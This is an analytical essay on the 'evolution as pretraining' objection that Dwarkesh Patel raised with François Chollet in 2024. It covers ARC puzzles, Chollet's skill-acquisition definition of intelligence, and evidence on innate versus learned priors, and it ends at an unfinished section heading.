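# The "evolution as pretraining" objection in the 2024 interview between Dwarkesh Patel and François Chollet

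## What Patel and Chollet said about evolution, children and ARC

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text, and increasingly images and sound, from very large collections of examples. Developers call the first and largest stage of this learning pretraining. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google and the creator of the Keras programming library, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of small visual puzzles, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Most people find the puzzles easy, but the language models of the next five years did badly on them. Chollet took this as a sign that these models store and retrieve patterns but do not adapt to anything new.

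In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Chollet on that view for an hour and a half in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. One of Patel's objections was that humans come to a puzzle with brains that natural selection has shaped over an immense span of time, and that this inheritance may do for a child what pretraining does for a model. If so, a child who beats a model may simply have had longer preparation. Researchers use the word "prior" for any knowledge or way of learning that a learner has before it meets a task. The dispute is over how much of the child's success is due to priors.

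### The prize and the puzzles

Patel released the interview on 11 June 2024, the day Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, opened the ARC Prize contest. Knoop said the prize pool was a little over a million dollars, with half a million for the first team to solve 85% of a hidden set of puzzles and publish its method (1:08:47). Entries had to run offline on one modest chip, which excluded the largest commercial models. Patel regretted this because he wanted to see what scale alone could achieve (1:18:08).

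Chollet and Knoop also described 85% as roughly what average people score. ARC Prize (2024) withdrew that comparison the next day because the published tests on people had used only an easier set of puzzles. Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, traced the figure to a New York University study of forty of these easier puzzles, in which about 84% of the online workers who tried each puzzle got it right.

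One of the smallest ARC puzzles, shown in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, uses two-by-two grids. In the first example, the top left cell is coloured and the other three are blank, and the answer is a grid with all four cells in that colour. The next two examples follow the same rule, with the coloured cell at the bottom left and a different colour each time. The test grid has a single coloured cell at the bottom right, and the correct answer fills the grid with that colour. Both the colour and the corner differ from those in the examples, so copying an earlier answer fails, and a single wrong cell counts as a failure. Other puzzles use grids of up to thirty cells a side and up to ten colours, usually with about three examples. Text models receive the grids as rows of digits instead of the coloured squares a person sees.

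Chollet designed the puzzles to need no language or schooling, only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge. This consists of a basic sense of objects and how they move and touch; agents and their goals; small numbers, including adding and comparing them; and the geometry of space, such as distance, direction, inside and outside. In the interview he said that any four- or five-year-old has this knowledge (0:28) and that language models "for sure" have it too (6:27). His comparison depends on both claims, because if child and model start with the same core knowledge, the difference in their results must come from something else.

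### How the objection fits together

Patel never used the phrase "evolution as pretraining". A reader has to piece the objection together from five remarks he made far apart in the conversation. He twice told listeners that he was playing devil's advocate (10:37 and 1:10:33), so he may not have believed the objection as a whole.

Patel put the objection most plainly at 8:04. He pointed out that models were only then starting to train on images, whereas "our ancestors have had to learn over billions of years of evolution" how to make sense of space and the patterns in it. He added that multimodal models, which are built from the start to handle images as well as text, might do much better at ARC as soon as they arrived. He also thought it was unfair to give models the puzzles as strings of digits, since a person would struggle with them in that format too.

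Half an hour later Chollet said he would be impressed by a model that reached 80% on ARC after training only on material related to core knowledge. Patel began to reply that children are "necessarily just trained on what we have in our genes" (38:59), and trailed off. The fragment is ambiguous, but together with the earlier remark it suggests that core knowledge is itself the result of training, most of which took place before the child was born. Chollet did not respond to the point about genes. Instead, he loosened his condition to let the model train on anything that did not explicitly try to anticipate the test. This concedes more than it seems to, because it sets no limit on the amount of general pretraining.

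At 57:04 Patel went further, suggesting that our ancestors' environment trained into them certain circuits that people need to produce their output. He asked whether a model that learns to reproduce human output wouldn't end up with the same circuits. At 59:50 he described cleverer people as having "better initializations", a term for the values inside a network when training starts.

The last exchange, at 1:30:08, is about childhood more than evolution. Patel said that some ARC puzzles rely on things he had seen while growing up, such as a ball bouncing off a wall in the arcade game Pong. He mentioned the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores from one generation to the next, and guessed that television and similar sources of visual patterns had contributed to it. He called all this the "fine-tuning" that humans get, borrowing the name for the smaller rounds of training that follow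 pretraining. Chollet answered that bouncing belongs to core knowledge. His 2019 paper had already listed it under contact between objects, with a puzzle that asks the solver to continue a diagonal line that rebounds off a red obstacle. Calling it core knowledge leaves open how a child acquires it, and a moment later Chollet agreed that people learn most of it in their first few years.

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

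1. A child who solves an ARC puzzle relies on priors: a grasp of objects, space and number, and some way of learning from a few examples.
2. The child owes those priors to evolution, and to a few years of looking at things and handling them.
3. Pretraining gives a model its priors, much as evolution and early childhood give the child hers.
4. The models that failed ARC in 2024 had received too little of the relevant pretraining, above all too little that was visual and spatial.
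5. Therefore the child's success and the model's failure do not show that models lack anything except training.
6. Larger models that learn from more of what people see and produce will acquire the same abilities.
7. Therefore more pretraining will be enough for ARC, and for the general intelligence that Chollet wants ARC to detect.

The weak version stops at step 5, with the conclusion that the comparison is unfair and proves nothing. That could be right even if pretraining turned out to be a poor substitute for evolution. The strong version continues to the prediction in step 7, which also depends on step 6. Evolution supports step 6 only by analogy. Natural selection worked on animals that had to find food and avoid being eaten, and it does not follow that learning to predict human output produces the same result.

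Patel moved between the weak and strong versions of the objection without saying so. His remark about billions of years supports the weak version, and the forecast about multimodal models that followed it belongs to the strong one. So does a calculation at 32:12, which he called naive. He reasoned that models at the time had fewer than a trillion parameters, while a human brain has 10 to 30 trillion connections, so the models were at least ten times too small.

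### The language with fewer than 200 speakers

Patel gave one piece of evidence for step 6. At 23:54 he described a result from Google's paper on its Gemini 1.5 model. Google's researchers had given the model a grammar book and a dictionary for Kalamang (Patel did not name the language), which has fewer than 200 living speakers and was absent from the pretraining data. The model could then translate into it. Patel said that he could not do the same for Spanish with a dictionary. He thought pretraining had given the model an ability to learn new things efficiently, on top of what it had already learned.

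Chollet gave two answers. He first said that if pretraining produced efficient learners, models would do well on ARC, where each puzzle is far simpler than a language (25:58). When Patel asked again, Chollet said he would assume that the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data and was reusing it (27:35). The first answer shows that whatever ability the model had did not carry over to ARC, but it does not explain the translation. Chollet presented the second answer only as a guess.

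Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this question in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, which neither man had available. They separated the grammar book's translated example sentences from its explanations of grammar and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family. They scored the translations out of 100 by their overlap with a reference translation. From English into Kalamang, the model scored 11.0 with no help, 22.6 with the explanations alone, 30.8 with the example sentences alone and 34.4 with the whole book. When the researchers formatted the example sentences neatly and added word-by-word glosses, the model scored 33.7 with those alone. Across all conditions, the score rose with the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt.

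On this evidence, the model matched words and phrases and made little use of the grammar, so it did much less than Patel supposed. The evidence does not fully support Chollet's view either, because the model could not have retrieved Kalamang words from memory and must have taken them from the text it was given.

More recent work suggests that training can improve models' ability to use the reference material they are given. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave small models dictionary entries, example sentences and passages of grammar, and used reinforcement learning to reward good translations. One model's score for translating English into Kalamang, which was not among the training languages, rose from 0.26 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average over five languages outside the training set rose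 from 0.18 to 0.27. The researchers also trained a copy of the model by the conventional method of imitating correct translations. That copy scored higher on varieties of Romansh that both had trained on, with 0.60 against 0.52, but only 0.09 on the five new languages.

This partly supports Patel, since a model acquired a habit of learning from context that transferred to languages it had not practised. But it acquired the habit in a separate stage of training with a different goal, whereas the strong version claims that pretraining alone can produce this result. The collapse of the imitating copy also suggests that more training of the wrong sort can make a model less adaptable.

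### Chollet's replies

Nobody put the evolution objection to Chollet as a single argument, and his replies to it are scattered through the interview. The first came before Patel had mentioned evolution. Patel had asked why a model's ability to handle novelty matters if its training already covers everything. Chollet answered at 4:12 that the world keeps changing. He said that in a static and predictable environment, evolution would have found the best behaviour and encoded it in our genes, as it has for many insects, which rely on fixed responses and don't need to learn anything. Humans are instead born with very little knowledge and a great capacity to learn.

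This counts against the strong version wherever that version relies on covering every case in advance, because no training set contains next year's events. It counts much less against the weak version, because the child also inherits a capacity to learn, which is worth far more than a few facts about objects. If natural selection could produce that capacity, Patel may reasonably ask why it does not count as a head start, and whether pretraining might produce something similar. With his language example, he tried to show that pretraining already had.

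Chollet replied to the complaint about images and digits at 9:09, saying that ARC grids are small and easy to write out as sequences, which language models handle well. He added that a model fine-tuned on some ARC puzzles can then solve small variations of them, so it has no trouble reading the grid or representing the rule. His reply weakens step 4, at least where the step blames the format, but doesn't refute it. A model may be able to express a rule it has practised and still lack the child's sense of which rules are likely, which a long history of seeing and moving might provide.

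The child comes into the argument properly at 13:25. Patel had brought up a small model by the researcher Jack Cole that had scored 35%. Chollet pointed out that it had practised on millions of artificial ARC puzzles. A five-year-old who sees ARC for the first time has never taken an IQ test, and all that she knows of use to her is core knowledge; yet she would do much better, he said. (He gave no measurements, only an estimate that a five-year-old would get over half the puzzles right.)

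This is Chollet's most direct reply to the weak version of the objection, and it implies that the model had more preparation for the test than the child did. The reply works if what children inherit is knowledge about the world, because ARC requires little of it and Chollet grants that models have it. It doesn't work if children also inherit a good way of learning, which Chollet had said nine minutes earlier that humans are born with. The reply also doesn't address the strong version, because comparing a child with a 2024 model tells us little about a model with ten times the training.

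When Patel suggested that human output might train human circuits into a model, Chollet said it was "a matter of degree" (57:19). He thought a memory that generalises only to nearby cases would not adapt well, and that a general system also has to search for new solutions. He quoted the psychologist Jean Piaget: "intelligence is what you use when you don't know what to do." Today, he said, is different from any day your ancestors lived, and you still manage. This counts somewhat against both versions, since no ancestor ever met an ARC puzzle and evolution cannot have stored the answers. But novelty is also a matter of degree, because a new day still has gravity, faces and solid floors, just as a new question to a language model still uses familiar words. Patel replied (58:39) that he did not doubt the importance of generalisation but wanted to know how much of it was already happening inside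 the models, which Chollet's point about ancestors cannot settle.

The last reply does Chollet's case the most harm. Patel asked what explains differences in intelligence between people. Chollet said at 59:18 that they are mostly genetic, that no amount of training data would turn an unintelligent person into Einstein, and that this points to the need for a better algorithm. His reply has some weight against the strong version, if variation among people reveals anything about the limits of machines, but it nearly concedes the weak version. Genes are a product of evolution, so if they determine how well a person learns, the child gets much of her ability to solve the puzzle from her ancestors. Patel saw this and agreed at once, which led to his remark about better initialisations.

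JWS (2024), who posts under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* by expressing scepticism that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. JWS sides with Chollet on most points and doubts that Patel was only playing devil's advocate. JWS argues that the two men talk past each other because Patel judges intelligence by what a system produces and Chollet by how the system produces it. JWS thinks Chollet is confident because he believes the world is too unpredictable to handle by memory alone, and that Patel mistook this belief for a definition rigged against language models. JWS is less sure who argued better about Kalamang, and finds it odd that a model could translate an unfamiliar language and still fail ARC.

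JWS's list of disagreements has no separate entry for evolution. The closest entry is about a different comparison Patel makes, between pretraining and the years of drill through which children learn mathematics (21:18). Chollet can answer that comparison much more easily, because a five-year-old has had almost no schooling but already has everything evolution gave her.

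## How to count inherited knowledge when measuring intelligence

Chollet had already tried to account for head starts in a 2019 paper, five years before Patel raised the subject. He argued that a score on a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can raise it at will by giving the system more knowledge or practice. He therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a learner gets out of what it already has and what it sees while learning. What a child already has includes whatever evolution gave her, so anyone who applies the definition must decide how to count it.

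### Three kinds of human prior

Chollet sorts the priors people are born with into three groups. Sensorimotor priors concern the body and the senses, such as the reflex that keeps a baby's gaze steady when its head turns. Meta-learning priors govern how a person learns. His examples include the assumptions that the world consists of parts that combine into larger parts, that events have causes, and that things are continuous in space and time. Knowledge priors are about the outside world and include the core knowledge behind ARC.

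Chollet sets sensorimotor priors aside as too specific to the human body. He argues that a fair test must control for knowledge priors, because a system that lacks them starts at a serious disadvantage on human tasks, while a system with far more of them can use them to raise its score. Meta-learning priors need no such control because, in his view, they are intelligence. The test is meant to measure how well a learner turns experience into skill, so subtracting that ability from the result would make no sense.

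This partly supports Patel. If the models of 2024 lacked the child's grasp of objects and space, the comparison was unfair by Chollet's own standard. But if evolution mainly gave the child a better way of learning, her inheritance explains why she is more intelligent and is no reason to discount her success.

Knowledge is hard to separate from ways of learning, though. Chollet lists continuity in space and time as a meta-learning prior, but the closely related idea that objects persist as a knowledge prior. When Patel asked in the interview why bigger models learn from fewer examples (36:55), Chollet answered that they have "more reusable building blocks". Those blocks are knowledge, and they also make the model a better learner.

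### The formulas

Chollet states his definition using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. H(S) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs S on some fixed general-purpose computer. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S given X as input. If X contains all the information in S, H(S | X) is close to zero. If X is irrelevant to S, H(S | X) is about as large as H(S).

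Let S be the shortest solution that reaches a chosen level of skill at a task, and let I be the learner in its initial state, before it has seen anything of the task. Priors are then

P = (H(S) − H(S | I)) / H(S)

or, in words, the share of the solution that the initial state already accounts for.

At each step t of learning, the learner is in state Iₜ and receives data dₜ. Experience is

E = Σₜ (H(S | Iₜ) − H(S | Iₜ, dₜ)) / H(S)

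which is the share of the solution that the data supply, added up over the steps. Data that repeat what the learner already knows add nothing. Data that it failed to absorb count again if they come round again.

The remaining quantity is developer-aware generalization difficulty:

GD = H(S | B, I) / H(S)

Here B is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. GD is the share of the solution that is not already contained in B or the initial state, I. Chollet also gives a simpler version that leaves out I. He included I in the developer-aware version because otherwise a developer who knows the test could build in the answers and get credit for generalisation.

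The core of the measure is the ratio

GD / (P + E)

so a learner does well if it crosses a wide gap with little to go on. In the full formula, Chollet averages this over many tasks and possible courses of training, weighted by how likely each course is, how much each task matters and how much skill it demands. Only courses after which the learner reaches the required skill count. A learner that fails therefore scores nothing, however poor its priors were, and the formula makes no allowance for a model that failed because it started with too little.

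### An invented example

Suppose a child and a model both solve a puzzle whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. The model was trained on similar puzzles and already contained nearly all of the solution. Every number in this table is invented.

| Learner | Held before the test | From the demonstrations | Left to bridge | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 60 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |
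| Drilled model | 95 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.02 |
| Child, with 30 inherited bits left out of P | 30 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |

The child and the model give the same answer, but the child's ratio is about twelve times the model's because practice left the model almost nothing to work out. This formalizes what Chollet told Patel about the five-year-old and Jack Cole's model.

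The last row shows what happens if 30 of the child's 60 bits are inherited ways of learning. If such priors are intelligence, they should not count against her, and leaving them out of P while holding GD fixed raises her ratio from 0.25 to 0.4. GD also depends on the initial state, so there is a case for leaving the 30 bits out there too. That widens the gap she has to bridge to 50 bits, and her ratio becomes 0.5 / 0.5, or 1. Her score is then four times the original for the same child and the same puzzle, only because part of what she inherited has been classified differently.

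### Where evolution and pretraining fall

A language model finishes pretraining before it is given the puzzle, so whatever it learned in pretraining is part of its initial state and falls under P. What a child gained from evolution and early childhood is also part of the child's initial state, so it falls under P too. To this extent, Chollet's own formula supports Patel's claim that pretraining and evolution play the same role.

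"On the Measure of Intelligence" gives less support to Patel's appeal to billions of years. P, its term for priors, depends on how much relevant information the learner starts with, not on the time or effort spent gathering it. Natural selection may have needed an enormous number of generations to find a few useful assumptions about space, but only the assumptions count. Supporting the objection therefore requires an estimate of how much relevant information evolution can pass on, and the age of life on Earth does not provide one.

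For models too, P counts only relevant knowledge. Chollet told Patel at 25:58 that even models with "100,000x more knowledge than you do" fail at ARC. Most of that knowledge, such as case law and the capitals of countries, is of almost no use in a puzzle about coloured squares, so it barely affects P. A model that has read most of the internet could have the same P as a five-year-old, or a lower one. The formula therefore hardly penalises broad knowledge, but broad knowledge is also poor evidence that a model started ARC with as much relevant knowledge as a person.

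We could start counting experience earlier, at birth for the child and before pretraining for the model, which would move childhood and pretraining from P to E. Because the formula adds P and E, this would make no difference for a learner that absorbs everything the first time. A wasteful learner would score lower, because data it fails to absorb count every time they recur. But anyone who starts the model's count before pretraining has to explain why the child's starts at birth and not with her distant ancestors, whose learning was extremely wasteful.

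### Whether ways of learning are exempt

Chollet exempts meta-learning priors in his prose but not in his formula, where P depends on the whole initial system, including its learning algorithm. If a child's assumption that the world consists of reusable parts makes the solution to a puzzle shorter to describe, that assumption lowers H(S | I) and raises P, just as a fact about objects would.

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because H measures the length of a program and ignores how long it runs. A blind search through every possible solution takes very few bits to write down, so a fast search method need not raise P much more than a slow one. If evolution gave the child a faster search, most of that advantage stays out of P, as Chollet's prose requires. The part that remains in P is her inductive bias, the tendency to favour some explanations over others before seeing any evidence.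 Most of Chollet's examples of meta-learning priors are biases of this kind.

Other researchers have followed Chollet's formula rather than his prose. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates his definition of intelligence as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and structural priors it requires. Under this definition, an inherited disposition to learn something lowers the learner's measured intelligence, as Patel's argument requires.

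The same question arises for models, because training can also shape how they learn. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) contrasts ordinary pretraining with "prior-training", which is meant to give a network useful biases without knowledge of any particular language. The entire prior-training dataset came from one 21-kilobyte Python file, so useful biases may take very little information to specify. The researchers also noted that if ChatGPT did well on their tests, nobody could tell whether it had good biases or had already been trained on the language.

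In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), researchers trained a model only on sequences from artificial "languages", with a new language for each sequence. The model could then infer patterns in natural language from the text it was given. This supports Patel more directly than the Kalamang result does, because the model had no natural-language training data to retrieve from. But the researchers designed this training to teach learning. Ordinary pretraining repeats the same languages and facts, and may teach much less about how to learn.

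The same rule has to apply to the child and the model. If ways of learning don't count as prior knowledge, the child's inherited talent for learning is a legitimate advantage, and so is any such talent that a model picks up in pretraining. If they do count, Patel is right that the child's score should be lowered, although a model that fails the puzzle still scores zero.

### Criticisms of the definition

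The most damaging published criticism concerns the mathematics. H depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language shifts H by at most a constant, and Chollet treats H as independent of the machine up to that constant. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objected that the constant can be as large as one likes and that it makes a ratio such as GD meaningless. If the numerator of GD is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, GD is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the same GD is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1.

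If we make the same change to the invented example, the extra million bits cancel out of the numerators of P and E, because both are differences, but not out of the numerator of GD. The child's ratio becomes about 12,500 and the model's about 10,200. Hers was twelve times the model's before the change, and now it is only about a fifth higher.

An obvious reply is to fix one language with as little built into it as possible, and Gurevich accepts this in principle. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine to address the same difficulty. The choice among natural machines had little effect on the ranking of the simple agents it considered. But even with a fixed language, no program can compute H, and Gurevich adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of it.

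Gurevich himself offers the best reply, which is that Chollet's approach does not really rest on this theory and can use it as inspiration. That is enough to defend ARC, which people can run without calculating H. It also means that people cannot use the formula to settle the dispute with Patel, because nobody can work out whether a real child's P is larger than a real model's.

Chen (2026) raises a different objection in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. Chen cites research showing that children learn better than adults, so a definition based on learning efficiency implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Chen takes Chollet to assume unlimited data, when E is meant to count how much data a learner uses. Chen's example of two students is stronger. One learns quickly and then slows down at 90%, while the other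 starts slowly and overtakes the first. Which of them is more efficient depends on the level of skill required. This hardly matters on a single ARC puzzle, since only a completely correct grid counts.

Others doubt that the definition captures what people mean by intelligence. Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, asked in a reply to Gurevich what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that rival definitions of artificial general intelligence measure different quantities rather than giving competing estimates of the same one. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that a definition based on performance could support the claim that AI had reached general intelligence, while one based on skill acquisition could not. Patel, who kept asking which jobs a model could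 do, could reasonably prefer a definition based on performance, and he would then not have to accept Chollet's exemption for ways of learning.

### Holding priors equal

Since nobody can compute P, Chollet tries to make it equal for all test-takers by limiting ARC to core knowledge. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say in *ARC Prize 2025* that the public training puzzles show test-takers all the core knowledge they need. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that the test excludes language for the same reason, since written English would disadvantage any AI without extensive training on text and any person who does not know English.

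The newest version of the test goes further in replacing the formula with things people can count. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small games that come without instructions. It measures efficiency by counting the actions a player needs on first encountering a game, excluding reasoning steps, and comparing that number with a human baseline. In terms of the 2019 definition, this roughly measures experience and assumes equal priors. The foundation considers two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This keeps the idea behind H(S | X) but uses programs that people can write.

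Such measures control only what a puzzle requires, so a learner can still bring more knowledge to it. Chollet's 2019 paper therefore adds a rule that systems with more extensive priors than humans should not be benchmarked this way. Read broadly, the rule excludes every large language model, and therefore also Chollet's comparison between models and children. According to Chollet and colleagues, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI nevertheless all reported ARC scores for their models in 2025, and the ARC team welcomed this as a sign that the test had become an industry standard.

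A narrower reading of the rule fits the formula better. P includes only information relevant to the task, so the rule should exclude only systems that know more than people do about the task itself. ARC Prize similarly warns against "extensive, task-specific prior knowledge" that humans lack, because the score then reflects how cleverly a developer encoded that knowledge. After Patel mentioned genes, Chollet settled on a similar condition, that the model should not have trained on anything that tries to anticipate the test. Under this reading, a model may take the test after broad general training but not after training on millions of ARC-like puzzles.

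Even the narrow rule is hard to enforce, since nobody can inspect a large model and list what it knows about grid puzzles. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that the field still needs methods to separate knowledge from reasoning. In the same report, they discuss CompressARC, a network by Liao and Gu with only 76,000 parameters, whose prior knowledge is easier to identify. It starts from random values, trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. All its priors are in the network's design, which shows that useful priors need not come from pretraining, though Patel could answer that Liao and Gu supplied them instead.

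The rule also matters much less for failures than for successes, because its purpose is to stop a system from passing with knowledge that people do not have. If a system fails despite having extra knowledge, the failure is more telling. The models that Chollet compared with children in 2024 were failing, so even on the broad reading, their wider knowledge does not undermine his comparison. A lack of something relevant that the child had would undermine it, and the rule does not prevent that.

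## How to establish what a child brings to an ARC puzzle

Patel's complaint about the comparison is justified if children bring something relevant to ARC that the models of 2024 lacked. A child could have got it from her genes or from her first few years of life. The size of the genome limits what she can inherit, and experiments on young animals and children give some idea of what she has at birth and what she learns later. Some of those experiments also test the claim, which Patel did not dispute, that a five-year-old can solve ARC puzzles.

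### How much evolution can pass on

In a footnote to his 2019 paper, Chollet described natural selection as an "extremely low-bandwidth" channel from the environment to an organism's genes. It transmits only information that affects survival and reproduction, and only about features of the world that stay stable for a very long time. He concluded that humans probably have little inborn knowledge that is unique to them, and that core knowledge is ancient and largely shared with other primates. If so, a child needs more than core knowledge to solve ARC puzzles, since macaques share much of that knowledge and aren't expected to solve them.

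The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, about 2,600 times as much.

The gap between what the genome can hold and what it would take to specify the brain's wiring is wider still. The neuroscientist Zador (2019) calls this the "genomic bottleneck" in *A critique of pure learning*. He estimates that the brain has about 100 billion neurons with over a thousand connections each, and that specifying where each connection goes takes 37 bits. A full wiring diagram would need about 3.7 million billion bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

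So a child cannot inherit anything like the trained weights of a large model, and evolution and pretraining can't be equivalent in that literal sense. But a short code can have large effects. Zador points out that a grid of any size can be specified by a single rule, that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. An instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules, also describes a superb player in one sentence, though the search for that network still has to be carried out.

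ARC may not need much inherited information either. CompressARC solves some of the puzzles using only the priors in the program that defines it, and a genome could hold many programs of that size. The arithmetic therefore rules out inheriting a finished network, but children might still inherit the few assumptions that make ARC easy for people.

### Whether evolution resembles pretraining

Zador partly supports Patel. He describes learning within one life as an inner loop nested in an outer loop of evolution over generations, and argues that training an artificial network has to accomplish what both loops do. By that reckoning, comparing a model's whole training with a child's few years of learning leaves out most of the child's preparation. But Zador also notes that a pretrained network can pass on all its connections to the next task, while an animal passes on only what its genome can encode.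 He suggests that this limit favours general rules for wiring and learning, which makes evolution look more like meta-learning, or learning how to learn, than like pretraining.

Patel later came to a similar view. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told him in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he thought of pretraining as "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot of built-in knowledge and ability. But Karpathy was wary of comparing models with animals because evolution had built so much into animals, such as a zebra's ability to run after its mother minutes after birth.

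This time Patel objected to the analogy. He said that the genome is too small to describe every synapse, and that evolution gives us "the algorithm to find the knowledge" rather than the knowledge itself (12:15). He put the genome at three gigabytes, which is about right at one byte per letter. He allowed that the analogy might hold if pretraining also teaches a model how to learn. Karpathy thought that pretraining both fills a model with facts and builds circuits for learning from whatever is in the prompt. He suspected that the facts hinder models, because they rely on them too much and cope badly with anything unlike the internet.

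This is a better objection than the one Patel put to Chollet, because it depends on how well pretraining teaches a model to learn, which researchers can test, rather than on how long evolution took. But Patel overcorrects in his new formula, because the zebra inherits a skill as well as a way of acquiring skills.

Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, suggested another way a small genome could have a large effect. He told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that evolution may have stored mainly reward functions, the signals that tell a learner what to seek or avoid. For example, a baby might be born with a reflex to flinch at anything small and dark that moves quickly towards her. Other parts of her brain would then learn from experience to predict the flinch,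 until the word "spider" was enough to set off the prediction. Patel remarked that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up very little space.

Marblestone called this a hunch. His main evidence is that surveys of the mouse brain have found many more specialised cell types in the older regions that produce such signals than in the cortex, where he thinks most learning happens. If he is right, a child inherits little knowledge that is directly useful in ARC, but her inherited rewards have guided what she has learned since birth. Pretraining has no such rewards, because its usual goal is only to predict the next piece of text.

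### Simulations of inherited ability

Two computational studies have tried to separate inherited skill from inherited speed of learning. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. They also trained a network with about 2,000 parameters, which served as the genome, to generate the larger network's connections. With no further training, a large network built this way recognised 94% of new digits, compared with 10% for a network with random connections and about 98% for a fully trained one.

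A short code can therefore carry a specific skill, but in this study the skill was of limited use for other tasks. When the researchers switched to pictures of clothing, the network with inherited connections learned slightly more slowly than one starting from scratch. With colour photographs, a network with inherited connections started with a higher score but improved no faster. Inheritance worked better when the researchers passed on only the first two layers of a network trained on photographs to one that had to read house numbers. Those layers helped more in compressed form than as exact copies, which fits Zador's idea that a bottleneck favours what is general.

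Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, found nearly the opposite pattern. They selected networks by their performance after a short period of learning, but the offspring inherited the parents' connections from before that learning, with small random changes. After 2,000 generations, the networks still started out balancing a pole for only about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained networks. On a second task, learning the attributes of plants and animals, the evolved networks also started badly, but 4,000 generations of selection had cut the training they needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148.

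This is roughly what Patel's later view predicts, an inheritance that contains no visible skill but makes learning about ten times faster. But the support is weak, because the networks evolved on the same task that the researchers then used to measure their learning speed, and they inherited all their connections with no bottleneck. The journal eLife, which published the study, called the evidence incomplete. An ARC puzzle requires the solver to quickly learn a rule that neither the solver nor any ancestor has practised, and neither study produced that kind of learning.

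### What is innate and what children learn early

Chollet has changed his account of where core knowledge comes from. In 2019 he wrote that evolution had written it "into our DNA", though he added that psychologists had not settled exactly what it includes. When Patel asked in 2024 whether core knowledge could be learned, Chollet said that people are born with a little of it and acquire most of it through experience in their first three or four years (1:31:22). Chollet and colleagues kept the newer view in their report on the 2025 contest, writing that children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four.

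Experiments that control what a young animal has seen can help to separate the two sources. Zador describes several.

- Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows. When foster mothers of one species raised pups of another, the pups went on to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.
- Monkeys that had grown up without seeing any faces preferred faces to other things when they first saw them.
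- When rat pups explored an open space outside the nest for the first time, a map of it formed in the hippocampus from "place cells", neurons that each become active at a particular spot. New maps form in each new place, so the rat seems to be born with the ability to make maps and has to learn what goes in them.

The rat experiment is the most relevant to ARC, because the geometry of space is part of core knowledge. It isn't conclusive, since the pups had already moved about inside the nest. The burrows show that detailed behaviour can be inherited through the genome, but a plan for digging a tunnel doesn't help solve puzzles with coloured grids. For humans, *Complex computation from developmental priors* cites evidence that babies recognise face-like shapes before they are born. That suggests some inborn sense of agents, but it doesn't show how much babies know about hidden objects or small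 numbers, which matter more in ARC.

Chollet's newer view weakens any objection that rests on evolution alone. If a child learns most of her core knowledge by watching things fall and putting blocks in boxes, that knowledge comes from a few years of experience rather than billions of years of selection. But those years are still a large head start. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day has had about 63 million seconds of sight, sound and touch by the age of four, and has influenced much of it by moving around and handling things. Zador makes a similar point about babies, who see few labelled examples but take in a huge amount of raw sensory data. Language models in 2024 had read far more than any child could, but they had little experience of this kind. Chollet's newer view therefore strengthens Patel's complaint that the models were short of visual and spatial training, even though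 it weakens his appeal to ancestors.

The change also affects what makes ARC fair. Chollet's 2019 rules excluded any puzzle that relied on acquired knowledge. If core knowledge is itself mostly acquired, the rules must instead separate what everyone learns from what only some people learn. This fits Chollet and colleagues' description of core knowledge as shared by all humans. Even if Patel happened to learn from Pong that a ball bounces off a wall, puzzles could still use the idea because everyone learns it.

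### Whether five-year-olds can solve ARC

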